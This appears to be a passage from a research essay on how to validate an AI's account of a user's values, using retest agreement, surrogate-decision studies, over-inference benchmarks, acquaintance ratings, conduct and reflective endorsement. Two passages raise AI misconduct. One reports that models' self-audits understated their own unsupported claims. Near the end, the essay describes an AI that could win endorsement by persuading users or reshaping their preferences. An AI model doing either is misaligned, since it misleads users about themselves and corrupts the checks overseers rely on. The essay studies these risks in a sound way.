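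Even the six-point lead might be luck. When the AI and the average-person guess disagree about a two-option dilemma, one of them must be right. If they disagree on 20 of the 100 dilemmas, a six-point lead means the AI was right on 13 of those and wrong on seven. Tossing a coin 20 times would produce at least 13 heads about 13% of the time. With 300 dilemmas and the same rates, the AI would be right on 39 of 60 disagreements, and a result at least that good would happen by luck less than 2% of the time.

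When a person would make the same choice as most people, a correct prediction can't show whether the AI knows anything particular about her. Researchers learn most from dilemmas where her account of her values implies an unusual choice. But if they use only those dilemmas, the AI's score no longer indicates how often it would predict her ordinary decisions correctly.

### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

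Normalised accuracy treats the woman's retest agreement, 85%, as the best possible score, but a perfect account could score higher. Slips in both rounds of her answers lower her retest agreement, whereas a prediction that always matches her stable opinion loses points only for slips in the round it has to predict.

Suppose she has a stable answer to every dilemma and departs from it with probability e each time, independently of what she did before. Her two answers agree if she gives her stable answer both times or departs from it both times:

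retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If e is .082, this comes to .843 + .007 = .85. An account that always gave her stable answer would match 1 − e of her first answers, or 92%. Its normalised accuracy would be 1.08, even though 1 is supposed to mean perfection. With 92% as the ceiling, the AI in the example has closed only 25% of the gap.

The true ceiling depends on how her inconsistency is spread across the dilemmas. Suppose instead that she never wavers on 70 of them and answers the other 30 at random. She would repeat all 70 answers and about half of the 30, so her retest agreement would again be 85%. In this case, 85% is the ceiling, because even a perfect account would predict only about half of the random answers correctly. Most people are probably somewhere in between, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants hardly wavered on easy kidney choices but often did on hard ones. Asking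 her more than twice would help show which dilemmas she is unsure about.

Retest agreement will also be too high if she remembers her first answers and repeats them to seem consistent. If she changes her mind between tests, it will be low even though the AI's account was right when written. A developer should therefore publish the AI's raw accuracy, the average-person guess and the retest agreement separately, because combining them into a ratio hides too much.

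### Simulations of 1,000 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced this use of retest agreement to score AI simulations of individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, using a script written by sociologists to ask about their life stories and views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and told it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart.

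One survey consisted of 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, beliefs and circumstances. The interview-based simulations matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of .85. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored .71, so using interviews closed about half of the gap between .71 and 1. Simulations given a paragraph that participants had written about themselves scored .70, no better than those given demographic facts.

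The .85 is a ratio, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, but readers can easily mistake it for raw accuracy. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a model predicted people's preferences and values with about 85% accuracy.

Park and colleagues later revised the paper and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. This time they included an average-person baseline for two of the tests. One was a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. The other was a set of economic games with real money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. The results are given as errors, so lower numbers are better.

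| Basis of the prediction | Average error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample average for everyone | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks apart | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On personality, the richest simulations closed about half of the gap between predicting the average person's answers and matching the participants' own consistency. In the games, they did no better than the sample average. The participants played fairly consistently, so their choices were predictable in principle, but two hours of conversation and a long survey didn't help the AI predict them.

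A model trained on the participants' own responses had a lower error in the games, 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. It could still beat the sample average because the median, not the average, is the best single guess when researchers score absolute errors.

Of the study's parts, the games most resemble a decision that tests someone's values, because participants gained or lost money. Park and colleagues found that the simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most. They suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. A chatbot that learns about the woman only from what she says could have the same weakness.

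A short written account of a person can still contain most of what a model needs to predict their survey answers. In other tests from the revised paper, replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript instead lowered it to 67.1%.

Not all of those answers concerned values, though. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the AI could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. Participants had also directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions during their interviews, even after the researchers removed 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions. A test of whether an AI can infer values should leave out questions about plain facts of a person's life and questions whose answers she has already told the AI.

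### Digital twins and profiles from text

Dividing accuracy by retest agreement also made Peng and colleagues' digital twins look better than they were. Peng and colleagues report that the same twins were 72% accurate in an earlier test, or 88% after this division. That test didn't compare the twins with a demographic baseline, and in the 19 later studies they were hardly more accurate than a demographic baseline.

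Park and colleagues' revised results are more favourable. In a check on 200 participants, simulations based on demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time, which confirmed that they mostly repeat the answers the model would give for anybody. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than the generic simulation (64%).

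The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies, and the choice of questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues' richest simulations could use a participant's answers to other questions in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues tested the twins on new subjects, such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. An AI that has learned the woman's opinions on work might predict her decision about a job much better than her decision about medical care.

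A detailed profile can predict less accurately than a short one. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) had models play types of customers in marketing tasks. When a type consisted of only an age and a gender, average accuracy was 61.8%. With detailed customer profiles, accuracy was 52.7% if an AI had generated them and 50.7% if experts had defined them. These were types rather than particular people, so the result doesn't show that information about a real person is useless.

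Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality questions and had the models predict the same people's answers on nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The main score measured how well the models reproduced the correlations between traits across the whole sample. The models did this very well, and better than a program that relied on similar wording.

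This score doesn't show whether the models predict individuals better than a guess based on the average person or on demographics, because knowing that anxious people tend to feel stressed only requires knowledge of people in general. The models also exaggerated these links. The correlations in Gemini 2.5's answers were about 1.4 times those in the human data. An AI with the same tendency might learn that the woman values independence and conclude too readily that she dislikes tradition.

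In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) report that models could recover personality scores from life stories that AI had written using 290 real people's questionnaire results. The average correlation was .75, or 85% of typical retest reliability. The experiment shows that one model can write a personality into a story and another can recover it, but a trait is much easier to find in a text written to display it than in a person's everyday messages.

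For text by real people, Wigler and colleagues cite studies with correlations of .37 to .53. These beat an average-person guess, because giving everyone the same score couldn't produce any correlation across people. But they don't show how much of the correlation came from clues to age, sex or occupation, which a demographic baseline would also capture. The studies also concern personality, so we can't assume that AI would infer values equally well.

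### How well relatives predict patients' choices

People are often wrong about the choices of those they know best. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the patients' answers.

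Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked were no more accurate than other next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference either.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia studies, gives a similar median agreement of 71%, but it offers more reason to think conversation helps. In one small study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about values with a researcher.

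A year after the first review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule was based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios where the researchers could apply both methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

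In some situations, surrogates did worse than the most common answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports the choices of 200 patients and their surrogates' predictions. These are the results for three of its four scenarios, with the last column calculated from the patients' answers:

| The patient's choice | Surrogate was right | Most common answer was right |
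|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −.02 to .18 across the four scenarios. The surrogates' 96% accuracy was high mainly because only five of the 200 patients refused the drug. The surrogates identified one of those five and wrongly predicted refusal for four patients who accepted it. As Cronbach's arithmetic implies, a judge with weak information about individuals loses accuracy by departing from the average.

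These results make surrogates a poor standard for AI. A chatbot could predict 70% of the woman's medical choices, as accurately as her family does, without having learned anything that distinguishes her from other people.

Patients' own inconsistency accounts for some of the surrogates' errors. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care. That figure counts patients, not changed answers, so dividing the surrogates' 68% by 70% would not show that they were nearly perfect. A fair comparison would need the same patients to answer the same scenarios twice.

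### AI predictions of patients' preferences

Researchers have begun to test whether AI could help surrogates or replace them. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing to build three models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic facts, one used information likely to be in health records, and one added richer information about personal preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

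This is a good reason to explore such tools in hospitals, but weak evidence that a model can learn someone's values. The model that used only demographic facts also beat the partners. Whether 70.6% is impressive depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 65% of the time.

Language models have reached about the same level. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng and a colleague showed GPT-4, now an old model, some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The improvement suggests that the model learned something from the choices, though part of what it learned may have been how patients in general weigh treatments.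 It also did better when the options differed more obviously, but a guess about the average person is likely to succeed in those cases too.

Earp and colleagues propose a more personal system, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and other records. They acknowledge that no one could fully check its predictions in real use, because a patient who has lost the ability to decide can't confirm them, and one who recovers may no longer think as she did before her illness. They recommend comparing such a system with surrogates on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. A chatbot's developer can check predictions more easily, because most users can answer new dilemmas, and answer them again later.

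### Choices that go against a person's values

People sometimes choose against their own values. The woman might accept a secure job because she is exhausted, or because her father begged her to, and regret it within a week. Even if she does value independence most, a prediction based on that would be wrong here, whereas one based on how easily she gives in would be right.

If such lapses are random, they will lower every account's score without favouring one over another. A steady pressure such as debt is a bigger problem, because it could push dozens of her choices towards security and make a false account look right. Researchers could ask her after each choice whether she stands by it, and score the ones she regrets separately. But the test would then rely partly on her own judgment again, and she may defend a choice simply because she made it.

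### Imaginary and real decisions

Most of the choices in these studies were hypothetical. Someone who says she would give up a permanent contract for more freedom loses nothing by saying so. Shalowitz and colleagues warn that surrogates may be less accurate in a real emergency, when they are under stress and have to understand the medical facts. Park and colleagues' study also gives reason for caution, since simulations that predicted survey answers fairly well had no advantage when participants played games for money.

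Real decisions are harder to use in a test. Researchers can't offer the woman 100 jobs, and once she has moved abroad, she can't make that choice again from the same position. They could instead give her small choices with real consequences, such as one between a fixed payment and a task she can organise as she likes, and repeat the offer a few weeks later. These choices might not predict larger ones, though, because someone who would risk ten pounds for more freedom might not risk her salary.

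### Predictions without reasons

A model can also predict a choice without identifying the person's reason for it. If the woman has always renewed her contract, the model can predict that she will do so again, whether she values loyalty or just dislikes paperwork. Earp and colleagues discuss an objection by Starke and the bioethicist Ralf Jox that a language model wouldn't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. They reply that whether it would depends on what "understand" means, and that people don't form all their preferences by reasoning.

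Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a related objection to personalised predictors. If a patient's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can read it directly, with more context than a model would preserve. If they don't, the model can at best rely on correlations in the population and present the result as her wishes. This is a serious risk for an AI that must always give an answer. But evidence can be indirect or scattered over a year of messages, where a relative or doctor might never find it. Comparing the model's predictions with an average-person guess and a demographic baseline would show whether it had found any evidence of the patient's own wishes.

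Researchers can test an account's reasons by changing one detail of a dilemma. Suppose the AI says the woman would refuse a promotion because the new boss is strict and she values her independence. The researchers could offer her the same promotion under a boss who leaves her alone. If the AI is right about her reason, she should now be more willing to accept. If her objection is instead that the new job has a longer commute, she will refuse both times. The researchers would score the account on whether it predicted both her answer and the change in it.

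The average-person guess should be handled the same way, because most people would rather not have a strict boss. An account shows knowledge specific to her when it correctly predicts that she will change her mind when most people wouldn't, or that she will refuse to when most people would.

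## Other standards: evidence, acquaintances, conduct and reflection

Predicting a person's choices tests an AI's account of her values as a whole, but doesn't show whether each claim in it is right. If the chatbot tells the woman with the job offer that status matters to her, a developer may want to check that claim. The developer could read her messages, ask people who know her, look at what she has done, or ask her again once she has had time to think.

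### Checking each claim against the user's messages

Someone can check an account against a user's messages by splitting the account into single claims and looking for messages that support or contradict each one. Over-inference occurs when an AI makes claims that go beyond this evidence.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured over-inference with MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 fictional users. A third of the users fitted common stereotypes and a third defied them. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes but revealed only three facts to the AI. Alex Chen, for example, mentions working as a software engineer in Seattle, going rock climbing, and having a cat that knocked over a coffee.

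Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It picked out 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels.

| Label | Average share of a model's claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates what the user said | 25.9% | Someone who said climbing was amazing enjoys climbing |
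| Reasonable: goes one common-sense step further | 32.5% | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | 10.5% | A software engineer has a modern, functional flat |
| Fabricated: has no basis in the evidence | 31.1% | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims, which both count as over-inference, made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the highest. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

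These rates depend heavily on the task. Models asked to describe a home they knew nothing about had to guess, and 58% of the claims in their answers were over-inferences. For birthday presents, where a model could suggest climbing gear, the rate was 27%. None of the tasks asked about values directly. The closest task, saying what stresses the user most in life, had a rate of 40%. When Sun and colleagues just asked the models what they could infer from the three facts, the judge faulted fewer than 5% of each model's inferences. So a developer may get a more careful account by asking the AI to list its inferences with reasons than by asking for a prose description of the user.

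The models also audited their own answers. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference (13%) but had the most according to the judge (49%). Kimi K2.5 reported the most (58%), although the judge put it at 43%. The rank correlation between the two rates was −.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more according to the judge. This finding is tentative because there were only 12 models, some of them from the same company, and the 95% interval runs from −.90 to +.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more leniently.

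A model's audits were more useful for comparing its own answers. They would correctly rank an answer with more over-inference than that model's median against one with less 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could therefore use an AI's self-audit to decide which of its claims to check first, but not to choose between AIs.

Unsupported claims may also pile up in an AI's memory. In a small pilot with two fictional users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time, although its instructions allowed it to remove entries that a new message contradicted.

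MirageBench measures whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Alex's full profile describes an introvert. A model that guessed this because Alex is a software engineer would be right, but the judge would still have to label the guess a stereotype. Similarly, the doctoral student in the VAPT study may have cared little about national security, even though the AI's only evidence was his silence.

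A supported claim can also be false. The woman may wish she didn't care about status, and so have written many times that she doesn't. An AI that repeated this would pass the check. The night-owl example shows how little evidence can count as support, since one late night is weak evidence of anyone's habits.

Even so, a developer can use the check to see which claims the AI had grounds to make. Sun and colleagues recommend tagging each stored claim as stated by the user, inferred by the AI from a particular message, or generated by the AI without evidence. The woman could then see that "status matters to you" was a guess before deciding whether it was a good one.

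### Asking people who know the user

Friends and relatives have often known a user for years and seen her do things she would never mention to a chatbot. With her permission, a developer could ask several of them to fill in the PVQ-RR about her and compare their answers with the AI's account. They shouldn't read the account first, because it could influence their answers, just as it could influence hers.

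The psychologist Simine Vazire has studied when friends judge a person's personality better than the person does. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she collected ratings of each of 165 people from that person, four friends, and up to four strangers. To find out who was right without relying on anyone's opinion of the participants, she observed them in a laboratory. In one task, which she describes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies, and coders looked for signs of anxiety in the videos.

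People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did. The two did equally well on assertiveness and talkativeness, which anyone can observe. Friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity, where people find it hard to be objective about themselves. Friends rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves, but the people they rated highest did score highest. Later research complicates the result for creativity, as *Believing in one's abilities* reports that people and those who knew them were often both at least somewhat accurate about it.

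Vazire's explanation makes opposite predictions about values. Much of what a person values is hidden from other people, which favours her own judgement, but some values are much more flattering to hold than others, which favours her friends' judgement. The woman might therefore be the better judge of how much she values freedom of thought, and her friends of how much she wants power. Vazire's laboratory tasks measured traits and abilities, so they didn't test this.

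There is good evidence that people know something about the particular values of those close to them. Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), in *Value structure and priorities*, studied 422 people in Poland, mostly pairs of friends, spouses, romantic partners or siblings. Each person filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values twice, once about themselves and once about the other member of the pair. For each value, the researchers correlated people's self-ratings with the other person's ratings of them.

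A correlation r has a more intuitive meaning if the ratings follow bell curves. Take any two participants who differ in how much they say they value something. The chance that the ratings from their friends or relatives put them in the same order is:

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Guessing would give 50%.

| Value | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | .53 | 68% |
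| Tradition | .51 | 67% |
| Personal security | .41 | 63% |
| Freedom of action | .31 | 60% |
| Being dependable | .20 | 56% |
| Face | .17 | 55% |
| Mean of all 19 values | .35 | 61% |

Raters couldn't have produced these correlations just by knowing what most people value. Nor were they just assuming that the other person was like them, since the correlations barely changed when Skimina and Cieciuch allowed for the raters' own values. Noise in short questionnaires also hides some of the agreement. Correcting for it raises the correlation for freedom of action from .31 to .47.

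People agree better about broad groups of values. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) found a median self-other correlation of .47 for the four regions of Schwartz's circle, close to the .51 for personality traits. It concluded that people can judge the values of those they know well "with remarkable accuracy".

Friends can agree with the woman's description of herself even if it is inaccurate, though. If she has told them for years that she is independent, they may describe her that way because she does. In Skimina and Cieciuch's study, participants' average centred score for power over others was also lower when they rated themselves (−0.95) than when a friend or relative rated them (−0.59). Participants may have played down their wish for power, or the others may have exaggerated it, and we can't tell from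 the ratings which happened.

Acquaintances give the wrong answer when a person hides a value from them. Suppose the woman has never told her father that she longs to leave, because it would hurt him. He would say that she values family and security above all, while a chatbot that has read her private messages might describe her values more accurately. Surrogates also make mistakes about which treatments patients would choose, which is another reason not to treat a relative's opinion as the truth.

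Asking several people from different parts of her life would reduce this risk. Connelly and Ones (2010) combined studies in which others rated the personalities of 44,178 people in total. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) summarises their results: family and friends were more accurate than coworkers, and several raters together predicted academic and job performance better than one. In their own study, Huang and Hadfi found that five to seven observers were enough, but both the observers and the subjects were language models, so the number may not apply to people.

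### Inferring values from conduct

A developer could also ignore what everyone says and look at how the user spends her time, how she spends her money, and which opportunities she takes. Records of conduct can correct people's memories. Vazire and the psychologist Matthias Mehl had people wear an audio recorder that switched on and off during their daily lives. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, Vazire recalls listening to her own recordings and being struck by how much time she spent alone. Thoughts she remembered expressing "were nowhere to be heard".

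But conduct depends on how well people pursue what they want, as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person's behaviour in every possible situation as:

behaviour = p(R)

Here R is a reward function, which gives each outcome a score for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is her way of turning those wants into actions, including all her mistakes. Suppose the woman always chooses secure jobs over jobs that offer more freedom. At least three explanations fit:

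| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| Secure job 1, free job 0 | She picks the job with the highest score |
| Secure job 0, free job 1 | She picks the job with the lowest score |
| Both jobs 0 | She picks the secure job out of habit, whatever the scores |

Each explanation predicts every choice she makes between such jobs. The first implies that she values security, the second that she values freedom but always chooses wrongly, and the third that she doesn't care. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. For any set of wants, however strange, some planner would produce exactly her behaviour.

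Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she chooses, so the two are about equally simple. The habit explanation is at least as simple, because it describes her behaviour and adds almost nothing. A realistic explanation would also have to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex than the absurd ones.

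Yet no friend of hers would take the second explanation seriously. People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that an AI given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data. For instance, if we assume that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and they know the facts, we can rule out the second explanation. Conduct can therefore still be evidence of someone's values, but any inference from it relies on an assumption about how people choose and is only as good as that assumption.

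A common assumption is that people choose what they want apart from random slips, and that their choices follow the formula reward models use to turn scores into probabilities. If the woman renewed her secure contract on nine of ten occasions, the formula implies that security scored 2.2 points higher than freedom, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) = 0.90. But if she renewed it because she dreads paperwork, that dread would influence her the same way each time, so an AI using the formula would mistake it for a wish for security and grow more confident in the mistake with each renewal.

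A better model would allow for particular kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes one that uses simulated movements around a simple grid to infer a person's preferences, her false beliefs and her tendency to give in to nearby temptations. Even with this model, a few actions often fitted several sets of preferences.

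*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. Without stronger assumptions about how she learns, an observer can work out her favourite option in each situation but generally can't work out how she ranks the others. A value profile consists of such rankings, so the conduct of someone new to the job market may reveal less about her values than it seems to.

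Changing the circumstances can help distinguish between explanations for a choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in economics and notes that experiments in different environments can potentially solve it. If somebody offered to do the woman's paperwork and she still renewed, dread of paperwork would be a less likely explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are better. Watching how she plays when she knows his cards would separate these explanations, if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

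*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that some questions can't be settled from any existing record, however long. Two people with indistinguishable records could want different things in a situation neither has faced. A method that uses only the records must treat them alike, so its chances of being right about each person add up to at most 100%, and it will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. A year of the woman's messages may contain nothing about how she would weigh a lifelong commitment. The proof doesn't apply if the AI can ask her.

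### Asking again after reflection

Asking the woman raises the same problems with her verdict, but a developer can give her a better chance of getting it right. The developer could seek her considered endorsement, which is agreement that a person still gives after information, reflection and time. She would write down her own priorities, then read the AI's account alongside decoys. Each claim would come with the best argument against it and an example of what the AI would do based on that claim, such as advising her to turn down a promotion. Two weeks later, she would mark each claim as right, wrong or undecided.

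This procedure respects her authority over her own values, which the other standards can override. Suppose she has always taken secure jobs, her friends think she puts security first, and a model of her choices gives the same result. She may have taken those jobs because her parents expected it, and on reflection she may reject the priority they gave to security. She can distinguish a value from a habit she regrets, which an observer can't do from her conduct. An AI that kept advising her to choose security would be right about her past but would serve a priority she has rejected.

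Her authority has limits. She can decide that independence will come first from now on, but her decision can't change whether it came first last year. The developer therefore needs to ask separately whether an account describes how she has lived and whether it describes what she wants to live by.

Reflection seemed to help participants in the West German energy forums, but it is unclear when someone has reflected enough. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such proposals "underdefined and disputed". They cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. They also cite evidence that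 the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. A person's judgement after reflection may therefore depend on which argument they heard last.

A more serious worry is that the AI may shape the reflection meant to test it. If the same AI writes the account, the counter-arguments and the examples, it controls most of what the woman reflects on. Waiting two weeks may not undo its influence, since false feedback about people's political opinions still affected their attitudes a week later. However, Vazire writes in her essay for the National Humanities Center that people's views of themselves hardly change when they get small doses of feedback about how others see them. But someone who consults a chatbot every day gets more than a small dose.

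An AI might even benefit from changing a person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they love the product. They also describe a simple model in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is slightly unsure what they are. It can expect a higher score if it turns her into someone whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Similarly, if a developer trains a chatbot to describe users in ways they endorse, it could succeed by being more accurate or by being more persuasive.

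Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's preferences when it leads her to act in ways that serve those preferences badly. But a developer would already have to know her preferences to apply this definition.

An experiment could measure how well reflection filters out wrong claims. Researchers would alter some claims in each account, for instance by swapping the order of two values, and warn users that some claims were wrong without saying which. A second system or a person would write the counter-arguments in the same way for real and altered claims. Researchers would then calculate users' sensitivity, or d′, from the shares of real and altered claims that users still endorsed after two weeks. Afterwards, they would have to tell users which claims had been altered so that nobody went on believing them.

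Even a well-tested endorsement wouldn't establish that the AI knew a priority beforehand, since the woman may have formed it while reflecting.

### Comparing the standards

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a user's first impression has at least seven alternatives, including the questionnaire, decoys and held-out choices.

| Standard | What it measures | What can fool it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
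| Values questionnaire | How the user describes her priorities | Wishful answers, misread items, having read the AI's account first | About 57 short answers |
| Choosing among decoys | Whether she recognises something particular to her | Familiar details, writing style, a mistaken self-image | Many separate passages and choices |
| Held-out choices | Whether the account predicts what she decides | Guesses that fit most people, steady pressures such as debt, imaginary stakes | Perhaps 100 dilemmas, answered twice |
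| Support in her messages | Whether the AI had grounds for each claim | True guesses that fail, false statements by the user that pass | Little of her time, but a reliable judge with access to her messages |
| Reports by acquaintances | How people close to her see her priorities | Values she hides, stories she has told everyone | Several people's time and some of her privacy |
| Conduct | What she does with her time, money and opportunities | Habits, mistakes, false beliefs, lack of options | Long and intrusive records |
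| Considered endorsement | What she stands by after reflection | Persuasion by the AI, the order of arguments | Weeks of waiting and independent counter-arguments |

Each of these has a weakness that can give a wrong account a high score. An AI could get a perfect score on the evidence check by quoting the woman's messages without ranking her values. It could predict most of her choices by knowing what people usually choose, and win her endorsement by being persuasive. It is much harder for a wrong account to do well on all three, because quoting her doesn't predict new choices and persuading her doesn't change what her old messages support.

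The advantage of combining standards can be calculated. Suppose the claim that she puts independence above security is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A check that passes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones doubles the odds when the claim passes, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If several checks make their mistakes independently, each one the claim passes multiplies the odds again:

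one check passed: 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the claim is true

three independent checks passed: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%

A single better check that passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones would raise the odds only to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

The multiplication fails if the checks share a weakness. The woman's questionnaire, her friends' ratings and her messages might all reflect the same story she tells about herself. In the extreme case, the three always pass or fail together, so passing all of them is no stronger evidence than passing one, and the chance stays at 67%. A developer would learn more by combining her questionnaire with choices that required her to give something up, and with ratings from acquaintances who have seen her make such choices.

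Real checks will fall between these extremes, and the developer can estimate how much their errors overlap by running them on altered accounts. If the friends and the questionnaire miss the same false claims, they should count as little more than one check.
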